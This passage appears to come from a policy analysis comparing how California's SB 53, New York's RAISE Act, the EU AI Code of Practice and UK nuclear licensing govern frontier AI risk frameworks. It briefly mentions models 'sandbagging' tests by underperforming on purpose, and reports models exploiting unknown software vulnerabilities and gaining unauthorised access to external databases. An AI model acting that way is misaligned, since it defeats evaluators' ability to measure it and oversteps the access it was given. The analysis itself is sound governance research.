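- its criteria for acceptable risk, including tiers of model capability, and an outline of the mitigations each tier would need;
- an estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier that its models have reached so far;
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead;
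- who is responsible for what, and how it will update the framework.

The signatory must finalise the framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of finalising it.

Most of the procedure is in the other nine commitments, which a signatory must follow whether or not it copies them into its framework. This differs greatly from California, where a developer's duties to test and protect its models come only from what it has written itself.

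The next commitment is to identify risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. A signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.

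The signatory then analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, working out how the model could cause harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. It also keeps monitoring the model after release.

An appendix covers the tests in detail. Testers must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant criminals or other misusers could, and minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests qualifications for the testing team, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Independent external evaluators must also test the model unless an exception applies, for instance if the signatory searched early and could not find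 anyone qualified.

If the signatory finds the risks unacceptable by its own criteria, it must reduce them before it proceeds. The Code lists eight kinds of safety mitigation as examples, including filtering the training data and releasing the model to vetted users first. The signatory can use these or others, but the mitigations it chooses must withstand attempts to defeat them, such as prompts designed to get around the model's refusals.

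The security rules leave signatories less choice. A signatory sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include outside groups not working for a state. The glossary defines such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Another appendix lists specific protections, such as a register of every device that holds the model's weights, at least 256-bit encryption, and a check at least every six months on who has access. A signatory can depart from a listed protection if its alternative achieves the same objective, much as a nuclear licensee can depart from relevant good practice. The whole security commitment stops applying to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

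The signatory documents this work in a model report for the AI Office. The report gives a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that others can interpret the results.

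The model report is the closest thing in any of the three regimes to a nuclear safety case. But a nuclear licensee is in breach as soon as it crosses a limit, while a signatory whose justification has failed must update its report within a reasonable time, and must restrict or withdraw the model only if it then finds the risks unacceptable.

The last three commitments cover internal responsibilities and resources, the reporting of serious incidents, and record-keeping. One recognised way to meet the rules on responsibility is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development. The signatory keeps its main technical documents for ten years and publishes summaries of its framework and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

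These requirements are hard to condense into one company document. METR based its example framework mainly on the Code but warned that the example might not fully adhere to it.

### Outcomes, processes and disclosures

A provision can require a result, a way of working or the release of information. Most provisions on framework content in California and New York require the release of information, whereas the Code has all three types.

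| Provision | Regime | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how the developer approaches capability thresholds | California | Disclosure, but the developer must then follow any process it describes |
| Describe in detail how the developer handles third-party assessment | New York | Disclosure, with the same effect |
| Review the framework at least once a year | California and New York | Process |
| Estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk | EU Code | Process |
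| Keep a register of every device that stores unreleased model weights | EU Code | Process, and close to prescriptive regulation |
| Meet the Security Goal | EU Code | Outcome, with a minimum that the Code partly defines |
| Ensure that systemic risks are acceptable | EU Code | Outcome, by criteria that the signatory defines |
| Give the AI Office a model report | EU Code | Disclosure |

The state laws require a framework to cover ten subjects, none of which is an outcome. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles of AI governance, including safety, accountability and data stewardship. It found only partial or vague alignment and concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent".

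This understates the duty to implement and comply with the framework, because a developer that discloses an intention and then ignores it can be penalized. It does fit the ten subjects themselves. The method also partly explains the low score, since the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while the legislature set out to write a transparency law.

### One risk under three regimes: biological weapons

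Suppose a developer wants to write as little as possible about the risk that its model will help someone make a biological weapon. In California, it might publish this (invented) passage:

> Our safety team considers whether each new model could give expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. If it concludes that a model could, we apply appropriate safeguards before release.

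The passage describes an approach to thresholds and mitigations, but includes no test, score or specific safeguard. A framework with similar sentences on the other required subjects would probably comply, although the Attorney General could argue that a team's opinion is not a threshold.

The statutory definition of catastrophic risk is stricter than the list on one point. It excludes public information only if the source is "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its own model by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers.

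In New York, the same developer would have to be more specific. It might write that it gives each model 200 multiple-choice questions on virology, sets the threshold at a score of 95%, and blocks any request containing one of 50 listed words if a model scores above that. This describes in detail how the developer handles the subject, but it is a bad plan. A multiple-choice quiz gives little indication of whether a model can coach somebody through laboratory work, and a user can easily avoid 50 words.

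A signatory of the EU Code couldn't stop there. CBRN is one of the four specified risks, so it has to appear, and the Code's version is broader than California's. It includes accidents as well as attacks, and covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, with no minimum number of casualties. The signatory would have to:

1. write scenarios of how someone might use the model to cause biological harm;
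2. define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached;
3. test the model with methods whose results are a good guide to its behaviour outside the test, which would probably rule out relying on the quiz;
4. test its safeguards against people trying to get around them, which would probably rule out the word filter;
5. estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, and justify to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable.

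The signatory still chooses the tiers, and its framework could cover them in about a page. Producing that page would take much more work than either state requires.

Companies' published frameworks usually fall between these extremes. OpenAI has three CBRN tiers. A model is in Tier 2 if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a serious danger without any single model appearing to add much. Tier 3 covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention. Tier 1 covers less capable models, though its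 examples include "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters".

These tiers are far more informative than the invented passage. But the document names no biological test, gives no pass mark and does not match specific safeguards to tiers. OpenAI states that it sets performance levels in advance to indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold, but the document does not include those levels. The document is only a public summary for EU purposes, so the AI Office may have more information.

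Google's framework has a similar gap. It has one CBRN threshold for "significant" harm and a higher one for "severe" harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, points out that the two thresholds differ only in that word, and that Google does not explain how to tell significant harm from severe harm in practice.

### Which document is legally binding

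SB 53 does not require a company to use its existing safety policy as its framework under the law, and Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for the purpose.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sets capability tiers for evaluating models against these risks. Anthropic said it would use the framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

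The RSP is fuller than the compliance framework in some ways but narrower in others. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that the new version no longer covered radiological and nuclear risks or mentioned cyber operations, all of which the compliance framework covers. In the new RSP, Anthropic promises to publish an assessment of the overall risk from its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. It also promises an annual third-party review of whether it has followed its main procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the latest of several revisions that year.

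The February rewrite also removed language implying that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic argued that pausing while others continued would let less careful developers take the lead. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its compliance framework, so a promise that appears only in the RSP is still voluntary.

OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, a 20-page document "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws. It is both OpenAI's California framework and the public summary of its EU one. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how OpenAI decides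 to release models, but does not make clear whether the legal duty therefore covers the appendix.

Writing one document for two legal systems has left some inconsistencies. OpenAI's general definition of systemic risk refers to "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas California's definition also includes serious injuries. The document uses California's definition elsewhere, so the difference is probably due to careless drafting, not an attempt to narrow the duty.

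OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a bigger problem. The Code requires measurable capability tiers for all four specified risks, and allows other criteria only for risks outside those four. OpenAI has tiers for three of these risks but describes its approach to the fourth, manipulation, as "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may well be right, since the harm from an influence campaign depends heavily on how people use a model at scale. But unless the full version for the AI Office contains the missing tiers, OpenAI does not appear to meet this part of the Code.

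Google seems to have kept a single document. It published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes the apparent absence of a separate compliance document, which it considers unnecessary. The new version adds earlier warning thresholds and raises the standard of security against misuse, but it is less specific about people's roles. Google may involve external parties "as needed", and the short governance section does not identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

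If a company uses a single document, the public has one text to check, but the company has a reason to delete its most ambitious promises, since it could face a penalty for breaking any of them. If it uses two, it can keep an ambitious policy, but the law binds it only to the other document, which its lawyers had good reason to keep modest.

SB 53 partly covers voluntary policies, because its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a voluntary policy described a safeguard that the company had already switched off, the Attorney General might have a case. A sincere promise that the company later dropped would be much harder to treat as a false statement.

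In its findings, the California legislature praised the frameworks that companies had already written, and Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because it would prevent companies from quietly abandoning such commitments later. For Anthropic and OpenAI, however, the law protects a new document rather than the earlier framework. If a company can write a new text to meet the legal minimum, that minimum matters a great deal, and California's is a description of how the developer approaches ten subjects.

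### Comparisons and scores

Before SB 53 took effect, researchers had compared mostly voluntary company frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* analyses the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, G42 and NVIDIA. It uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP and version 3.0 of Google's framework, both of which the companies have since replaced.

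The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) is more directly relevant because it compares company documents with the measures in the EU Code. It covers eight companies and lists frameworks for five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. All five frameworks date from April to September 2025, so the comparison predates both separate compliance texts.

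The institute also slightly overstates the Code's requirements when it describes the Code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". In the final text, the tiers must be measurable, but the signatory can define them purely by a model's capabilities. A company could therefore set a precise capability threshold without stating any limit on risk, and a reader who relied on the institute's wording would fault it for omitting something the Code does not require.

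The Code requires signatories to search for other systemic risks as well as the four it specifies. A useful test of the newer documents would be whether they cover dangers that governments have not already named. OpenAI refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks, but its legal framework lists only the Code's four categories.

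## Whether the laws set a level of safety to be reached

Section 22757.15 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four violations for which a large developer can incur a penalty: failing to publish or transmit "a compliant document", making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. The section sets no penalty for running too high a risk of catastrophe.

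The statute defines catastrophic risk only to specify what a framework must discuss. A developer must describe how it assesses the chance that its model will contribute to killing more than 50 people, but no provision sets a maximum acceptable chance.

Two phrases in the statute come close to setting a standard. One is "adequacy of mitigations". The developer must describe how it reviews this adequacy before it releases a model. If it found its safeguards inadequate and released the model anyway, it would be in breach only if its own framework prohibited the release.

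The other is "due care", which appears in the last of the legislature's findings. It says that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain why a legislature acted and do not impose duties, although a court may use them to interpret an unclear provision. This finding would give a court little help, because it describes the legislature's intent as "to create more transparency" and then introduces due care with "but", as something safety also needs. New York copied the sentence and changed "but" to "and", which is surely too small a change to create a duty.

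American tort law still generally requires people to take reasonable care, so victims could sue a developer that carelessly released a dangerous model. But they would normally have to be injured first, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what any company could pay. SB 53 also prevents California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, for instance, could not add the limit that the state left out.

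### How thin a framework the Attorney General could reject

If SB 53 contains a test of whether a framework is adequate, it is most likely in the phrase "compliant document". The Attorney General can seek a penalty for an inadequate framework if it does not count as compliant.

By contrast, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does not require "any level of sufficiency", and that a company could state, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

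A developer probably could not comply with SB 53 by publishing a page that says it does nothing to manage, assess or mitigate catastrophic risks. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for doing these things, so such a page is arguably not a framework. The Attorney General would also have a good case against a developer whose framework omitted one of the ten required subjects.

A document that covers everything badly is much harder to attack. Suppose a developer writes that it protects its unreleased model weights with a shared password, which staff change once a year. The law requires it to describe its approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", and it has done so. The Attorney General could argue that a practice "to secure" the weights has to be capable of securing them, especially as SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally. A court might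 accept this argument if the practice were completely useless. But many practices are better than useless and still not good enough, and the statute gives a judge no way to decide how secure the weights must be.

To count as a "compliant document", a framework therefore probably has to be complete, and perhaps also sincere. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) similarly finds that nothing in California law sets a substantive standard for a frontier model to meet before release.

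### California's vetoed duty of reasonable care

California's legislature had passed such a standard in August 2024. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and to some models fine-tuned from them. It also required developers to write their own rules, in a document called a safety and security protocol, but the protocol had to specify protections that would, if successfully implemented, satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm covered mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes that a model carried out with limited human oversight; and other harms of comparable severity.

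The developer had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It could do neither if an unreasonable risk remained.

A developer could therefore have followed its protocol exactly and still have broken the law. The drafters evidently foresaw this, since they required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement assessing the risk that compliance with the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm.

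The bill also gave courts some help in deciding what reasonable care was. Four considerations were relevant but not conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

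The comparison with other developers resembles the use of relevant good practice in nuclear safety. If every other leading developer encrypted its model weights, the one that didn't would have needed to explain why. The comparison would have been less useful where the whole industry shared a weakness, which is a good reason not to make it conclusive.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected mainly to its scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting, and he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. He agreed that developers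 must adopt safety protocols and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message does not mention reasonable care or unreasonable risk.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not fit these reasons well. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applied the framework duty only to companies with large revenues, so it is at least as focused on size as the bill he vetoed. But it dropped the duty of reasonable care, which he had not singled out. His remark about stringent standards may have referred partly to that duty, and other critics attacked the vetoed bill for creating new liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Still, the veto message is weak evidence that California examined an outcome duty and found it unworkable.

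### New York's bar on unreasonable risk

New York's governor signed a law that required developers to meet a safety outcome, and then had that requirement removed. The original RAISE Act, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

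The Act had two further requirements of the same kind. A developer had to implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk before deploying a model, and its safety and security protocol had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk if they worked. The second requirement was part of the definition of a protocol, so the Attorney General could have argued that an unreasonable plan did not count as one. This came close to requiring that the document itself be adequate, and neither state's current law has an equivalent.

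The drafters made the developer answerable for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable consequence of those activities, and a different design, security measure or safety procedure could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. She signed the amendment that replaced it on 27 March, so an outcome duty for frontier AI appears to have been in force in New York for about a week.

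Hochul opened negotiations over the bill by proposing to replace its entire text with California's, according to Lapowsky in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Legislators won back several points, including faster incident reporting and the words "in detail" and "handles", but not the ban on unsafe models. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that developers would instead only have to provide a warning in their safety plans. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), doesn't require even this warning. Its closest requirement is that a large developer publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model.

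Hochul justified the change by saying the bill was not specific enough. She wrote in her memorandum that the changes would have developers publish frameworks "with standardized criteria to promote transparency" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Berman and Oberfield also report that technology companies had pressed hard for a softer law.

Her complaint had some merit. The Act did not define "unreasonable risk", listed no factors like those in SB 1047, and gave no agency the power to write rules explaining the term. A lawyers' summary on JD Supra noted that later regulation or litigation would have to settle its meaning. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the Attorney General would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. But the Attorney General could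 only have brought a case, and a court would have decided it. Even so, a company about to release a model would have cared a great deal about the Attorney General's opinion.

Legislators can fix vagueness by adding detail, though. The word "adequate" in a nuclear licence is just as undefined, and ONR has explained what it requires in principles and guides. New York could have listed factors relevant to unreasonable risk, or had its new office publish guidance on it. Instead, the amendment repealed the vague duty and added detail about the subjects a framework must discuss.

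### Acceptable risk in the EU

The European Commission's Code lets each signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk, but requires the signatory's justification to cover the overall risk as well as each systemic risk separately.

The signatory must also build in a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of what it can do, and that someone gets around the safeguards. For example, if a signatory's threshold is a score of 60 on some dangerous task, and its past tests have typically underestimated models by 10 points, it should probably act at 50 or below.

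The Code does not state how much risk is acceptable, so a developer that wants to run a high risk could write lenient criteria. The AI Office could object on several grounds. The tiers must be "appropriate", the justification must be sound, and the framework as a whole must be "state-of-the-art". One of the Code's recitals says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Another calls for interpreting every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which makes it harder to defend criteria that satisfy the wording but leave a serious danger in place.

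Article 55 of the AI Act also applies, whatever criteria a signatory chooses, so the AI Office can use its enforcement powers to tell a developer that its safeguards are insufficient even if it has met all its own criteria. Nobody has this power under the California or New York laws.

Article 55 is weak because it does not state how far a provider must reduce risk. Suppose a provider halves the risk that its model will help with large cyberattacks, and the AI Office thinks this is not enough. The provider will say it has mitigated the risk, as the article requires, and the AI Office will answer that mitigation must be proportionate to the danger. In a similar dispute, ONR could rely on the test of reasonable practicability and a body of recognised good practice. The AI Office has the Code, but under the Code, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the provider's own criteria.

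### Two developers that keep their word

In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, each train a new model and run the same trial, in which volunteers without scientific training try to write a workable plan for producing a dangerous pathogen. In both trials, 20% of the volunteers who have only a search engine succeed, compared with 55% of those who also have the model, so each model raises the success rate by 35 percentage points.

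Alder's framework requires strong safeguards once a model adds 10 points, while Birch's requires them at 60. Both developers follow their own frameworks. Alder spends two months building filters and paying outside experts to attack them before it releases its model, and Birch releases its model immediately with no extra protection.

Both have complied with California's law. Birch has to publish a summary of its assessment and the results, so outsiders may learn about the 35 points and pressure Birch. But the Attorney General can't seek a penalty for the risk itself. The result is the same under New York's law, as long as Birch describes its threshold and its trial in detail.

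Suppose Alder had promised eight weeks of expert testing and stopped after seven. It would have violated its own framework, and the Attorney General in either state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Birch would still be complying with the law, even though its model is much less well protected.

SB 1047 would probably have reversed this result. Birch would have had to convince a court that it took reasonable care, and Alder's protocol would have been evidence against Birch because the bill made comparison with similar developers relevant. Alder's missing week would also have counted against Alder, but the court could have weighed it against the quality of everything else Alder did. Under the original RAISE Act, a court would have had to answer the same basic question about Birch with less guidance.

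In the EU, Birch would have to explain to the AI Office why a threshold of 60 points keeps the risk acceptable, and what safety margin it had included. The AI Office would also have Alder's framework, and could ask why Alder considers 10 points dangerous while Birch accepts 59. It could then require Birch to do more, but it is much less certain that it would, or that its decision would survive a challenge in court.

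If the two companies were nuclear licensees, ONR could find Birch's arrangements inadequate and direct it to stop before anyone had misused the model. Birch could try to show that the cost of filters like Alder's was grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove, but that would be difficult when Alder had just built them in two months. ONR could also act against Alder if one more cheap safeguard would have reduced the risk further, because obeying its own strict framework would be no defence.

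### What kind of regulation each regime is

The differences come down to whether the firm has to achieve a result, and who can decide that it has fallen short.

| Regime | Result the firm must achieve | Who can find the result insufficient | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None, except any that the developer writes into its framework | Nobody | Management-based, with disclosure |
| RAISE Act as amended | None, with the same exception | Nobody | Management-based, with more detailed disclosure |
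| EU Code | Acceptable systemic risk, by the signatory's own justified criteria | The signatory, then the AI Office | Management-based with a partly self-defined goal, and some prescriptive rules |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Mitigation of systemic risk, to no stated level | The AI Office, subject to the courts | Goal-setting, but with a vague goal |
| SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court | Goal-setting and management-based |
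| UK nuclear site licence | Adequate arrangements, with risks as low as reasonably practicable | ONR | Goal-setting and management-based |

The two state laws that are in force or about to be are therefore not goal-setting regulation. Both legislatures labelled their requirements as transparency measures. California's law is officially named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's framework duty appears under the heading "Transparency requirements".

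The exception in the table could matter in practice. If a developer writes in its framework that it will not release a model whose risks are unacceptable, SB 53 obliges it to keep that promise, and the Attorney General could try to prove that the developer broke it. SB 53 can thus work as goal-setting regulation for any developer that makes such a promise, but developers have little reason to make one.

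### Why a developer might promise less

Alder, too, has an incentive to draft cautiously, because its promise of eight weeks of testing gave it no legal protection and led to the only violation in the example.

An outcome duty gives developers some reason to write an ambitious protocol. Under SB 1047, a good protocol would have helped a developer show that it took reasonable care, so an ambitious one would have offered some legal protection as well as some legal risk. The bill also required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, so vague drafting would itself have been a breach. SB 53 has no comparable rule for frameworks. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in the transparency reports that accompany new models.

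There is little evidence that developers respond in this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its argument on the text of the law, and nobody appears to have measured how company frameworks changed once they became binding. Anthropic and OpenAI did write separate legal documents, which is consistent with the theory.

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause development fits less well, because it removed that language from its voluntary policy, not its compliance framework. Companies evidently also weaken promises that are not legally binding.

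The fines are also small. A maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework. If developers do write vaguely, ordinary legal caution and fear of bad publicity probably explain it better than the fine does.

A proper study would count the specific, checkable commitments in each company's framework before and after SB 53 took effect, and separate companies that keep one document from those that keep two. Starting in January 2027, New York's requirement of detail should have the opposite effect to SB 53's and increase the number of such commitments, which may make each law's effect easier to see.

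### The case for setting no level yet

California's approach has a serious defence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led at Newsom's request, based its recommendations on an ethos of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while delay may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and later laws can draw on the evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as creating the information that future AI policy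 will need.

Nobody knows what a 35-point gain on a written exercise means for the chance of an actual attack, so nobody can be sure that Birch's 60-point threshold is too lax. The gain could matter a great deal, or very little if most of the difficulty lies in the laboratory. If a legislature had written Alder's 10 points into law, it could not have justified the number, and developers would have concentrated on that one trial and given less attention to dangers it did not measure.

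Such a number would also be hard to change. An official who proposed relaxing the limit from 10 points to 30, even with excellent evidence, would seem to be making biological weapons easier to build. Britain's nuclear dose benchmark became a target in practice though it had no legal force, and a statutory number would probably influence practice more strongly.

The California legislature expected SB 53's definition of a frontier model to go out of date, so it required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. A limit on catastrophic risk would presumably need revising at least as often.

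There is also a political argument for restraint. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that a federal executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and it considers even the current California and New York laws possible targets. Agencies would have more reason to challenge a law that could keep a model off the market.

The scientific argument is strong against numerical limits and compulsory tests, but much weaker against a general duty of care. SB 1047 did not set a pass mark, so reasonable care might have required a written quiz one year and a supervised laboratory trial two years later, without the law being amended. Both dropped duties could have developed with the science, as the British duty has.

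The remaining worry is who would apply such a duty. ONR employs specialist inspectors, with decades of practice to draw on. A California judge would have had four considerations and the testimony of opposing experts, and a cautious company might have held back a useful model because it could not predict the verdict. This is a good reason to be nervous about SB 1047 as drafted. But the problem lies with the institutions, and California could collect disclosures for years and still have no one qualified to decide whether a framework is good enough.

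The disclosures are also limited as evidence. The public receives summaries, which developers may redact. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use go to Cal OES and are exempt from California's public records law, so independent researchers will mostly depend on the anonymised annual reports that Cal OES must produce from 2027. The California experts wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient", in a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes. They called for independent verification, citing tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

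The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible, if AI capabilities advanced suddenly. Ziosi and colleagues report that some previously hypothetical risks were documented within a year of the law's passage, as models exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

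The two main statements of the defence, the California report and the Carnegie report, are not fully independent, because Cuéllar helped lead the first and worked on the second. He has since joined Anthropic. These connections do not make the argument wrong. The Carnegie report also acknowledges that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter".

The defence is an argument for delay, so it weakens as evidence accumulates. Some legislators already think it is time to set minimum standards. In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, introduced the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), which would require minimum standards for frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That November, California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even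 stronger* (2026).

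## Who controls changes to a framework

A large developer in California can change its framework whenever it likes, and no official has to agree. SB 53 has three rules on revision:

1. The framework must describe how the developer approaches revisiting and updating it, "including any criteria that trigger updates".
2. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate".
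3. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

The California Legislature did not define "material", so the developer initially decides whether a change needs a justification. The justification must be honest, because the law bans misleading statements, but the law sets no other standard for it. A developer could write that its old threshold was delaying its products, and if that were true, the justification would probably comply.

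The 30-day deadline for publishing a change starts when the change is made, so a weaker rule can be in use for a month before the public hears of it. The developer also doesn't have to mark what it altered, so readers have to compare the new version with a saved copy of the old one to find the changes.

New York has the same yearly review and 30-day deadline for disclosing changes, as Morrison Foerster explains. Its new office can impose additional reporting and publication requirements, which might let it require earlier notice of changes. It is much less clear that the office could insist on approving them.

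### Assessments and deadlines under the EU Code

The EU Code requires a signatory to carry out a "framework assessment" every 12 months after it places a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its framework is no longer adequate or that it is failing to follow the framework. Examples of such grounds in the European Commission's text include a change in how the signatory develops models, safeguards that have become less effective, and serious incidents or near misses that suggest a model's risks are unacceptable.

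In the assessment, the signatory considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months. It also lists every instance since the last assessment in which it did not follow the framework, gives the reasons, and plans remedies if this might happen again. It must then make any appropriate update without undue delay. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days, the same deadline as for the original framework.

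The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 probably gave OpenAI grounds for an early assessment under the Code. It may have done the same for other signatories, because the Code counts incidents involving "similar models". Under SB 53, OpenAI could have waited until the following spring to review its framework, since it had published it only in late May, unless its own criteria required an earlier review.

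Under the Code, the AI Office cannot veto an update to a framework. But the updated framework must still be "at least state-of-the-art", which limits how far a signatory can loosen it. This limit depends partly on what other developers do. If they all relaxed the same safeguard, the AI Office would find it harder to argue that the state of the art still included it.

### Reviews and reorganisations at a nuclear site

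Condition 15 of the British nuclear licence requires licensees to make adequate arrangements for the "periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases". ONR can also order a licensee to review a subject ONR chooses, by a deadline ONR sets, and to submit a report. If a pump failed at a similar plant abroad, for example, ONR could order the licensee to review its own pumps that month. Neither state law gives any official a comparable power over an AI developer's framework.

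ONR can also revise or withdraw an approval it has given, so a change can start with the regulator. It can require a licensee to put alterations to particular documents before the licensee's own nuclear safety committee. If the licensee intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.

OpenAI has a somewhat similar internal body, the Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, this group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. But SB 53 does not require OpenAI to tell the state when its leadership rejects a recommendation.

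Condition 36 covers changes that might never appear in a safety document. The licensee must maintain adequate money and staff to operate safely, and adequate arrangements to control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety. It must classify each change by how much it could affect safety and justify the change in writing, and ONR can direct the licensee to halt it.

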